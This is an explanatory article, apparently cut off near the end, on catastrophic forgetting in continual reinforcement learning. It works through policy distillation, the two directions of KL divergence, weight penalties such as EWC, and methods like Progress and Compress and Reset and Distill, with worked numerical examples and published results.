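# Policy distillation against forgetting in reinforcement learning, and the problem of value drift

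## What does it mean for a trained policy to forget?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent that trains on one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, and researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Policy distillation is a common remedy. A saved copy of the earlier agent serves as a teacher, and training penalises the current agent when its choices depart from the teacher's. This protects the agent's actions. It does not directly protect the agent's estimates of future reward, which can also go wrong as tasks change, a problem that goes by the name of value drift. ("Value" here always means expected future reward and has nothing to do with moral values.)

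### States, actions and values

A robot arm might first learn to open a drawer and then learn to push a block across a table. At each step, the arm's state includes the positions of the gripper, the drawer and the block. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and receives a reward, which might be 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a final reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent expects a return of 0.86 if it needs 15 steps to reach the reward and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route.

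A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction for newcomers, defines two value functions for any policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from first taking action $a$, whether or not $\pi$ favours it, and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

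$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the gripper is on the drawer handle, and the policy pulls with probability 0.8 and pushes with probability 0.2. If pulling has a Q-value of 0.9 and pushing has a Q-value of 0.4, then V is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The advantage is +0.10 for pulling and −0.40 for pushing.

Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates V or Q. Training raises the probability of actions that the critic estimates to be better than average and lowers the probability of the rest, so an error in the critic can change these probabilities in the wrong direction.

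The critic can learn in two ways. It can compare its estimate with the return the robot collected once an attempt is over, or it can use one of its own estimates to correct another, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and most textbooks call bootstrapping. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic moves its estimate of $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. If the estimate for the current state is 0.70, the step earns nothing, and the estimate for the next state is 0.90, the target is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.89 and the estimate moves up. Bootstrapping doesn't need complete attempts and usually makes better use of data, but any error in the next state's estimate carries over into the target. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that the estimates can even diverge when an algorithm combines bootstrapping, a neural network and data from a policy other than the one being trained.

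Such data usually comes from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which the algorithm draws random samples. The algorithm can reuse each transition many times, and the random sampling breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps. By default, the buffer doesn't keep transitions indefinitely. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes a sliding-window buffer, which drops the oldest samples first and holds 100,000 in one experiment. With that buffer, no drawer data would remain after 100,000 steps of pushing the block.

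### One task after another

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as a stationary decision process, in which the states, actions, dynamics, reward function and discount factor are all fixed. Opening the drawer and pushing the block are separate tasks. In the sequential setting, the agent encounters tasks in an order it does not control, and researchers then test it on all of them. In transfer learning, only performance on the new task counts. Multi-task learning differs from the sequential setting because the agent has access to all the tasks throughout.

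It is less obvious than the test implies that an agent should keep every old skill. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that someone who learned tennis when young may play badly after years without practice, and we don't usually consider this a defect in how people learn. But it is reasonable to expect a household robot to remember how to open drawers if it will still need to do so next month.

The difficulty of limiting forgetting depends on what the agent may keep from earlier tasks. Stored data helps most. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual World* that an agent with unlimited resources could limit forgetting by keeping every sample and rehearsing them all, though this would take a lot of computation. The agent could also keep a copy of the old network, which takes far less space than the experience used to train it.

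The third is a task label. Agents in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks with one million training steps each, have a separate output layer for every task. This works only because the agent is given the label, as it cannot identify the task from the 12 numbers it observes. Other researchers withhold the labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call this task-agnostic learning and consider it closer to real applications, where an agent may have to infer from its data that the task has changed.

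### Forgetting is not interference

Learning to push a block damages a policy's ability to open a drawer because one network serves both tasks. Each update changes the network's weights to improve performance on the current data, and once the block task starts, nothing in that data preserves the drawer skill. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes this mechanism as training on the second task altering the weights that mattered for the first.

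Another possible explanation is that the two tasks do not fit into one network. If the drawer and the block are both within reach and the robot has no task label, the same state requires a different action for each task, and no single policy can do well at both. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) calls this interference and distinguishes it from forgetting, in which a later task overwrites an earlier one although a single network could have held both. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses "catastrophic interference" as a synonym for forgetting. Interference can also be constructive, when tasks help each other.

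To tell the two apart, Rolnick and colleagues compared three ways of training on three tasks from DMLab, a suite of simulated 3D environments. They trained a separate network on each task, a single network on all three tasks at once, and a single network on the tasks in turn, in a repeating cycle. The total amount of experience per task was the same throughout.

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
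|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in sequence | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |

The second row is slightly higher than the first, by 11% on the first task and less on the others, so the tasks do not interfere destructively. One network can therefore hold all three skills, and the drop in the third row, 38% below separate training on the first task, must come from the order of training.

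Each score is a cumulative average, the mean of all scores on that task from the start of training to the end, including periods when the network was training on something else. A policy that scored 30 half the time and 6 the other half would average 18 without ever performing at that level. So 17.99 does not measure the final policy's skill, and it is compatible with collapses and quick recoveries. Rolnick and colleagues saw such recoveries in a separate experiment on Atari games, where an agent without protection against forgetting lost its skill at a game but rapidly regained it when training on that game resumed. For a task late in the cycle, the average also includes scores from before its training began, which do not reflect forgetting, so the first task gives the cleanest comparison.

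The experiment settles the matter for three tasks that happen to be compatible. It doesn't show how forgetting depends on task similarity, which *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* still lists as an open question.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Most later work reports separate numbers for final performance, for loss on old tasks and for gain on new ones. The standard recipe comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who devised it for image classifiers. After each task, they test the model on every task and write the results in a table, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. Here is an invented table for the robot, with success rates in place of accuracy and a third task, pressing a button:

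| Tested after | Drawer | Block | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Block | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Button | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Final average performance is the mean of the last row: (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.60.

Backward transfer compares the last row with each earlier task's score just after its own training. The drawer score fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and the block score from 0.80 to 0.60, so backward transfer is (−0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.40. A negative number means forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later training had improved the old skills.

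Forward transfer, as originally defined, is how much training on earlier tasks improves performance on a new task before any training on that task. Before training on the block task, the policy scored 0.15 on it, compared with 0.05 for an untrained network. Before training on the button task, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.10. Forward transfer is the average of the two gains, (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

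All three have variants, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one each uses. Pan and colleagues define forgetting as the drop on each earlier task, with negative drops set to zero so that an improvement on one task cannot offset a loss on another. Wołczyk and colleagues keep negative drops but average over all tasks, including the last, which the policy has had no time to forget. Applied to the robot's table, the first formula gives 0.40 and the second 0.27.

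Even the sign of forward transfer can depend on how it is measured. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the score right after training on a task with that of a separate model trained only on that task. If separate networks reached 0.90 on the block and 0.95 on the button, the same robot would have a forward transfer of −0.075. Wołczyk and colleagues instead measure learning speed. They take the average success rate over the whole period of training on a task, subtract the average from a run on that task alone, and divide by the largest improvement possible over that run. If the robot averages 0.60 while it learns the block and a fresh robot averages 0.50, the transfer is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. This measure is probably the most informative for reinforcement learning, because experience is hard to collect and a head start that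 saves no training time is of little use.

Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A robot that never learned to open the drawer has nothing to forget, so its backward transfer looks perfect. Scores from the end of training also miss anything that was lost and then regained during training, as *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) notes about its own end-of-training measure. That work also trains on the same tasks over several cycles, so the block task comes both before and after the drawer task, and forward and backward transfer can't be clearly separated.

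### Stability, plasticity and the families of remedy

Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity the ability to learn new ones. The simplest way to get perfect stability is to stop learning, so a remedy for forgetting has to be judged on both. On *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues found that many existing methods coped fairly well with forgetting but had weaker forward transfer as a result, and struggled to beat simple baselines on it.

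Weight penalties, the first family of remedies, discourage changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. While the network learns task B, EWC adds to the loss for B a separate cost for every weight that moves. For a weight $w_i$ that stood at $a_i$ when training on task A ended, the cost is

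$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight. Its stiffness $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if that weight moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its $F_i$ is 10 and 0.0125 if its $F_i$ is 0.1, so training mostly changes the weights that task A hardly used. The stiffness needs to vary between weights. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues used equal stiffness on an image task, the network kept more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

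They also tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, using a network that estimates Q-values, with no separate actor. They capped the score for each game at 1, the human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, and with it the agent learned several games. The agent also had other help, including some parameters reserved for each game and a short-term replay buffer for each game it had recognised, so the result does not isolate the effect of EWC.

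A second family, replay methods, keeps some of the old experience and mixes it into later training. Rolnick and colleagues' CLEAR is a replay method that adds a form of distillation. A third family gives each task its own parameters and freezes them afterwards. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that forgetting is then zero by construction if the agent knows the task labels. However, later tasks can no longer improve earlier skills, and storage grows with the number of tasks.

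Distillation, the fourth family, lets the weights change but holds the network's outputs in place by training it to match a saved copy of itself. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato objected early on that a network whose old predictions stay fixed can never get better at old tasks. They are right in principle, but this limitation may matter little in practice, because Wołczyk and colleagues found negligible backward transfer on their robot tasks.

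## How does copying an old policy work, and why copy actions instead of values?

Distillation began as a way to compress classifiers. A small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, which carry more information than the correct label alone. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Green, Vineyard and Koç, 2019) gives the example of a food classifier that, when shown an apple, also assigns some probability to pears and peaches but very little to foods that aren't round. A policy outputs probabilities too, one for each action, so the method works in reinforcement learning with few changes.

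### The loss, step by step

Suppose the robot has learned to open the drawer and is about to start on the block. The algorithm first saves a frozen copy of the policy, called the teacher. It then keeps a sample of states from the drawer task, runs the teacher on each one and records the action probabilities. The network that continues training is called the student, and it starts out identical to the teacher.

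Each training step then has two parts. The algorithm computes the usual reinforcement learning loss on fresh data from the block task. It also draws a batch of stored drawer states, runs the student on them, and measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the recorded ones. The total loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

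where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $B$ is the set of stored states, and $\beta$ sets how much the old policy counts. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that in one drawer state the teacher pulls with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and pushes with probability 0.1. After some training on the block, the student's probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 = 0.184 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

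Policies like this one compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it raises the score for pulling and lowers the other two. The correction gets weaker as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

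This is why the penalty rarely keeps the student's probabilities exactly equal to the teacher's. If the block task lowers the score for pulling with a steady gradient of 0.15, the task and the penalty balance when the student's probability of pulling is 0.15/$\beta$ below the teacher's. The student's probability is then 0.55 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.65 for $\beta = 3$. In a real network, the tasks act on shared weights rather than separate scores, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a larger $\beta$ generally means more stability and less plasticity. *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the two losses with equal weight.

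*CIDER* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a real robot that learns six tasks in turn, such as hanging up a toothbrush and closing a phone box. Training alternates between updates on the new task and distillation updates, and the ratio between them (1:1 in the main experiments) plays the role of $\beta$. The final policy succeeded in all 100 trials of every task, while every alternative tested, including replay and EWC, forgot at least one task. The critic trained only on data from the current task, so nothing kept its old estimates from changing.

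The robot's movements are continuous, so its policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each movement instead of a list of probabilities. If the student and teacher have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. A student whose average movement is 1 cm off has a divergence of 2 nats where $\sigma$ is 0.5 cm, but only 0.125 nats where it is 2 cm. The same error therefore adds a larger penalty where the old policy was more precise.

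### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, forward KL, averages over the teacher's actions. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the student's actions. In the drawer example, reverse KL is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.192 nats.

The two numbers are close here, but they can be far apart. Suppose a cup stands in the gripper's way. The teacher goes round it on the left or on the right with probability 0.495 each, and goes straight ahead, knocking the cup over, with probability 0.01. Here are two students that have drifted from this policy in different ways:

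| Student's probabilities (left, right, straight) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is large when the student has almost given up an action that the teacher often takes, even if the remaining actions work just as well. Reverse KL is large when the student often takes an action that the teacher avoids. The student in the second row is clearly worse, since it knocks the cup over 30% of the time, but its forward KL penalty is smaller. Still, keeping both routes would be useful if something later blocked the left one.

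Both versions are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the direction matters while the student does not yet match. With cross-entropy, a closely related loss, the direction also changes the policy the student ends up with. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) shows that minimising cross-entropy averaged over the student's actions produces a student that always takes the teacher's most probable action. For the drawer teacher, this loss is 0.80 for an exact copy and 0.36 for a student that always pulls.

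Researchers have not settled on one direction. Li and colleagues use reverse KL, as does *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), while the paper that introduced distillation to reinforcement learning uses forward KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the direction and the learning rate separately in language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The direction mainly affected how well the student did its task and how varied its outputs were, while the learning rate determined how much it forgot. These students learned from a stronger model rather than from earlier versions of themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about robots, but it suggests that direction may matter less for forgetting than the size of the updates.

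### Three ways to copy a Q-network

The paper in question is by Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*. Their teachers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), each trained on one Atari game. A DQN has no separate actor, and the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. So there were no action probabilities to copy, and it would have been natural to copy the values. The researchers let each teacher play, stored the frames it saw along with its Q-values, and trained new networks on this data with three different losses:

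- Best action only: the student learns to predict the teacher's highest-valued action, and the loss is $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_{\text{best}}|s)$.
- Squared error: the student learns to reproduce all the Q-values, and the loss is $\sum_a (Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a))^2$.
- KL divergence: a softmax turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities, and the loss is the forward KL between these and the student's probabilities.

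The softmax in the KL loss has a temperature $\tau$, which divides the teacher's Q-values first:

$$p(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_{\text{old}}(s,b)/\tau)}$$

Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures. Applied to a state with Q-values of 10.00, 9.98 and 9.50, they give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Q = 10.00 | Q = 9.98 | Q = 9.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
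| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the student's target is close to random play, although the teacher would always take the first action. At 0.001, the target puts nearly all the probability on the best action. A temperature of 0.01 worked best in the experiments. In this example, it makes the preferred action clear but still shows that the second was nearly as good.

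This is the reverse of the usual practice with classifiers, whose output probabilities tend to be very peaked, so researchers raise the temperature to bring out the smaller ones. Green and colleagues explain that Q-values are expected returns, not probabilities. When they are close together, a small copying error can put the wrong action on top. An actor's output needs no sharpening because it already consists of the probabilities with which the agent acts. Green and colleagues trained students to copy actors directly, without a temperature, and those with a quarter of the teacher's parameters averaged 94% of its score over ten Atari games. Low temperatures are still used when the teacher is a Q-network, for example in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on controlling mobile phone networks.

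Rusu and colleagues compared the three losses on four games. The student networks had the same architecture as the teachers, and the scores are percentages of the teacher's score:

| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

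Every test game began from a position that a professional human player had reached, so the students could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves from the start. The three losses rank in the same order in all four games, but the differences are small on Freeway and Pong, and on Q*bert even the student trained with squared error beat its teacher. Most of the evidence against squared error comes from Breakout. The KL loss also had an advantage because the researchers chose its temperature using the same four games. The experiment shows that KL is the safest choice of the three, but it doesn't show that copying values generally fails.

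Rusu and colleagues wanted to compress finished policies and merge several into one network, not to prevent forgetting. Students with 15 times fewer parameters performed about as well as their teachers, and a single larger network trained on ten games averaged 89.3% of the teachers' scores. In the merging experiments, the student switched games after every episode, so no game was absent from training for long. The student also had a separate output layer for each game and was given the game's identity.

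In another experiment, closer to the problem, the researchers distilled a DQN while it was still learning, using a new copy of it as the teacher each time it set a high score. The DQN's score swung widely during training, while the student's was much steadier and ended up about as high. A saved copy can thus protect a skill from the instability of ordinary training, but the agent was playing only one game.

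### Why squared error fails

If a student swaps the first two of the earlier Q-values, 10.00, 9.98 and 9.50, its squared error is only 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, but it now chooses the second action. Another student estimates every value 0.5 too high, at 10.50, 10.48 and 10.00. Its squared error is 0.75, more than 900 times as large, yet it acts exactly like the teacher. Squared error doesn't measure whether the student chooses the teacher's action. KL on the softmax works much better here, giving a divergence of 1.52 nats when a student swaps the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12.

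Rusu and colleagues report that their training reduced the squared error, so poor optimisation did not cause the low scores. They add that different actions in Atari games often have nearly equal values, because the agent makes 15 decisions a second and can often correct a bad one at the next step. Where rewards are rare, most actions also lead to much the same return.

Confusing two actions with nearly equal Q-values can do a lot of harm if the student does it repeatedly. In the example, a single mistake lowers the value by only 0.02. But if the student makes a mistake of this size at every step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total loss is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, a fifth of the original value.

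The second objection to copying values is that Q-values have no fixed upper limit, which Rusu and colleagues thought made them hard to learn. The problem gets worse when one student copies several teachers. If the Q-values are around 100 in one game and around 1 in another, a 1% error adds 1 to the squared-error loss in the first game and 0.0001 in the second, so training will do little to correct errors in the second. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) had this problem in *Actor-Mimic* when they tried to merge several Atari players into one network. They found it difficult to distil the experts' values directly, so they switched to matching softmax probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. The same concern about reward scales comes up in Progress and Compress, a later method for learning tasks in sequence.

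Rusu and colleagues also expected policies to be easier to copy because they have lower variance than value functions. They show two Pong frames that differ by only a few pixels but have different Q-values. A network that copies the values has to reproduce such differences even where they don't affect which action is chosen. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other two.

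### Later evidence on copying values

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the comparison for a different reason. They argue that bootstrapping makes a network fit abrupt changes in value before it learns the overall pattern, and that the network then tends to memorise states one by one. A new network trained on the finished estimates should avoid this. They trained teachers on four Atari games and distilled each in two ways. In value distillation, the student copied the Q-values of all actions with a squared error. In behavioural cloning, it learned to predict the action that the teacher took, with an extra term for the entropy (the spread) of its probabilities. In research on forgetting, however, behavioural cloning usually means matching the full action probabilities of the agent's own past policy.

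Behavioural cloning matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. Lyle and colleagues also added random noise to the screen images and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. Both kinds of student were more consistent than the teacher, and the cloned policies were the most consistent. This agrees with the 2015 result, although the test measured consistency under noise rather than whether a skill survives later training.

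Another experiment by Lyle and colleagues suggests that the form of the value target matters. Students that copied the values of all actions did much better than students that copied only the value of the action taken. Copying advantages also worked well. In this experiment, the advantage was the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions, which turns Q-values of 10.00, 9.98 and 9.50 into advantages of 0.17, 0.15 and −0.33. A network with a 1% error would be off by about 0.1 on the Q-values, five times the gap between the two best actions, but by at most about 0.003 on the advantages.

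Squared error may be partly to blame. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict the right bin, with some probability on the neighbouring ones. Compared with squared error, this improved performance by 67% on a robot manipulation benchmark and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many Atari games. However, the paper attributes much of the benefit to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. These networks learned by bootstrapping, which makes the targets shift, whereas a frozen teacher's targets stay fixed.

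Value copying has worked most clearly in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict either the chess engine Stockfish's best move or its estimate of the chance of winning. When each network had 40 million training examples, the ones that predicted values were about 250 Elo points stronger than the one that copied the best move, a gap at which the stronger player scores roughly 80%. The values lay between 0% and 100%, so scale was not a problem. The choice of loss made little difference. A network trained on binned values solved 82.0% of a set of chess puzzles, and one trained with squared error solved 80.8%.

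This ranking of values and best moves is the opposite of the one Rusu and colleagues found. It is still consistent with their preference for KL, because a softmax keeps some information about how good the alternatives were, which a single best move leaves out. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying the full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test it.

Values can also help an agent decide when to copy. Czarnecki and colleagues distilled flawed teachers in 1,000 small grid worlds, replacing the teacher's preferred action in 25% of states. Students that copied the policy in full levelled off at 2 to 4 points. Adding the true reward to their training brought them to about 6.5, and copying the teacher only in states where its value was higher than the student's brought them to about 7. Such selective copying requires good estimates of both value functions,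 which an agent may not have.

Researchers tried copying values early on and set it aside for reasons they stated and partly tested. But these reasons apply mainly to an agent that picks its actions by ranking the copied values, or that learns from teachers with very different reward scales. The drawer robot has an actor to choose its actions, and if every task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its values all lie between 0 and 1. The case against copying values is much weaker for this kind of critic than it was for the Atari networks.

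## How is distillation used over a sequence of tasks?

An agent that learns a sequence of tasks has to copy its old skills repeatedly, and there are three main ways to organise the copying. First, a separate network can learn each new task and then pass the skill to a network that is kept across tasks. Second, a single network can keep learning while a frozen copy of its earlier self acts as teacher. Third, a chain of networks can follow the acting policy, each changing more slowly than the one before, so that the agent doesn't need to know when one task ends and the next begins.

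### Learning the task first and copying it afterwards

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, used two networks of fixed size. The active column learns the current task, and the knowledge base holds the skills from all earlier ones. If the knowledge base can already open the drawer and the block task begins, training goes through two phases:

1. Progress: the algorithm freezes the knowledge base and trains the active column on the block, with no penalty for forgetting. Extra connections feed the knowledge base's internal features into the active column, which can reuse them.
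2. Compress: the algorithm freezes the active column and trains the knowledge base to match its action probabilities on states from the block task.

The loss in the compress phase is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \rho F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is the active column's policy for task $k$, $\theta$ stands for the knowledge base's weights, and $\theta^{\text{old}}$ for their values before this phase. The distillation term only teaches the new skill. The old skills depend entirely on the second term, which is a version of the EWC penalty, so the method stores no old states.

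Ordinary EWC keeps a separate set of importances $F_i$ for every task. Schwarz and colleagues replaced these with one running total, which they multiply by $\rho$ before adding each new task's importances. With $\rho = 0.95$, a task from ten tasks ago counts for 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 of its original weight, so older skills fade gradually. They also rescale each task's importances to the same overall size. Without this step, a policy nearly certain of its actions would get more protection than a more random one, because small changes to its weights produce larger changes in KL divergence. They chose to distil policies because the loss then doesn't scale with a task's rewards.

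They tested how well the method learned a new Atari game after one to five other games. The scores are percentages of what a network trained only on the new game achieves:

| Earlier games | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and Compress, active column reset for each game | 127 | 129 | 125 | 129 | 128 |
| Progress and Compress, no reset | 131 | 127 | 114 | 106 | 101 |
| Fine-tuning one network | 117 | 125 | 117 | 105 | 98 |
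| EWC | 55 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 54 |
| EWC with a running total | 53 | 53 | 49 | 50 | 57 |

The advantage of about 28% lasted only if the active column started each game with fresh weights. Both forms of EWC reached about half of normal performance, presumably because their penalties left a single network too little freedom to learn.

This table measures only plasticity, since the scores for Progress and Compress come from the active column before compression. For retention on Atari, Schwarz and colleagues give learning curves over five visits to each of six games. The knowledge base did clearly better than the alternatives in several games and about the same or slightly worse in the rest. They give exact figures for a different test, recognising handwritten characters from 50 alphabets in turn. After one pass, the knowledge base averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for a single network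 with the running-total penalty and 88.3% for separate networks. The second network added almost nothing to the average, and earlier skills still faded.

### When the old network gets in the way

The extra connections in Progress and Compress rely on old features helping with new tasks. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) found a case where old features hinder learning instead. They trained two standard actor-critic algorithms, SAC and PPO, on three simulated robot-arm tasks: sweeping an object into a target, pushing one past a wall, and closing a window. Starting from random weights, both algorithms learned the pushing and window tasks well. But after learning to sweep, both failed completely at pushing, even though nothing penalised the network for changing.

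Ahn and colleagues concluded that the network failed at pushing because of the particular task that preceded it, an effect they called negative transfer. If the network had lost its general ability to learn, it should also have failed at the window task, which came last, but it did much better there. Four published remedies for such a loss also left success at pushing far below normal. The team then ran 780 two-task experiments and found that the severity of negative transfer varied with the tasks, their order and the algorithm.

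Their remedy, Reset and Distill, gives up on transfer between tasks:

1. An online actor and critic with random weights learn the new task.
2. The finished actor performs the task, and the algorithm records the states and the actor's action probabilities.
3. A second, offline actor learns to match these records and, at the same time, a small sample of records from each earlier task.
4. The algorithm adds a small sample of the new records to its store and resets the online actor and critic.

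The offline actor's loss has one term for the new task and one for the old tasks:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s \in D_k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big) + \sum_{(s,\,\pi_j) \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_j(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here $D_k$ contains the new records, and $M$ holds the stored samples from each earlier task $j$. The new skill uses forward KL and the old skills use reverse KL. This choice followed two existing conventions and was not based on an experiment. The second step needs fresh data because many actions in the replay buffer from training differ from those of the finished actor, so using the buffer can produce a worse copy.

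Ahn and colleagues compared the method with others on long task sequences. They chose an Easy sequence with little negative transfer, a Hard one with a lot, and a Random one of eight tasks. Transfer in this table is the success rate just after training on a task minus the success rate of a network trained on that task alone. The figures are for SAC, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Transfer, Easy | Transfer, Hard | Transfer, Random | Forgetting, Random |
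|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.19 | 0.78 |
| EWC | −0.07 | −0.46 | −0.26 | 0.67 |
| Progress and Compress | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| ClonEx | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| Reset and Distill | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

ClonEx is the most informative comparison for Reset and Distill because it copies old skills in much the same way but has no separate learner. It trains one actor throughout and penalises that actor for departing from stored action probabilities. The two methods forget equally little, but Reset and Distill learns new tasks better, so a separate, freshly initialised learner improves plasticity and has little effect on retention. The Hard sequence favours Reset and Distill by design, but the gap is also large on the Random sequence.

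The two methods that rely on weight penalties, EWC and Progress and Compress, forgot nearly as much as plain fine-tuning. In a separate test on the sweeping, pushing and window tasks, Ahn and colleagues switched the resets and the extra connections of Progress and Compress on and off. Only the version with resets and without connections learned to push. The old features themselves seem to have interfered with learning, although the test covered only one sequence of three tasks. The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to Atari games and another set of simulated control tasks.

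### Choosing where to start

Always starting from random weights wastes useful knowledge if the robot has already learned a very similar task. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAME, a method with a fast learner for the current task and a meta learner that holds all the skills. When a task begins, the agent briefly tries out the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a random network, then starts training from the most successful one. For the robot tasks, this trial takes ten episodes.

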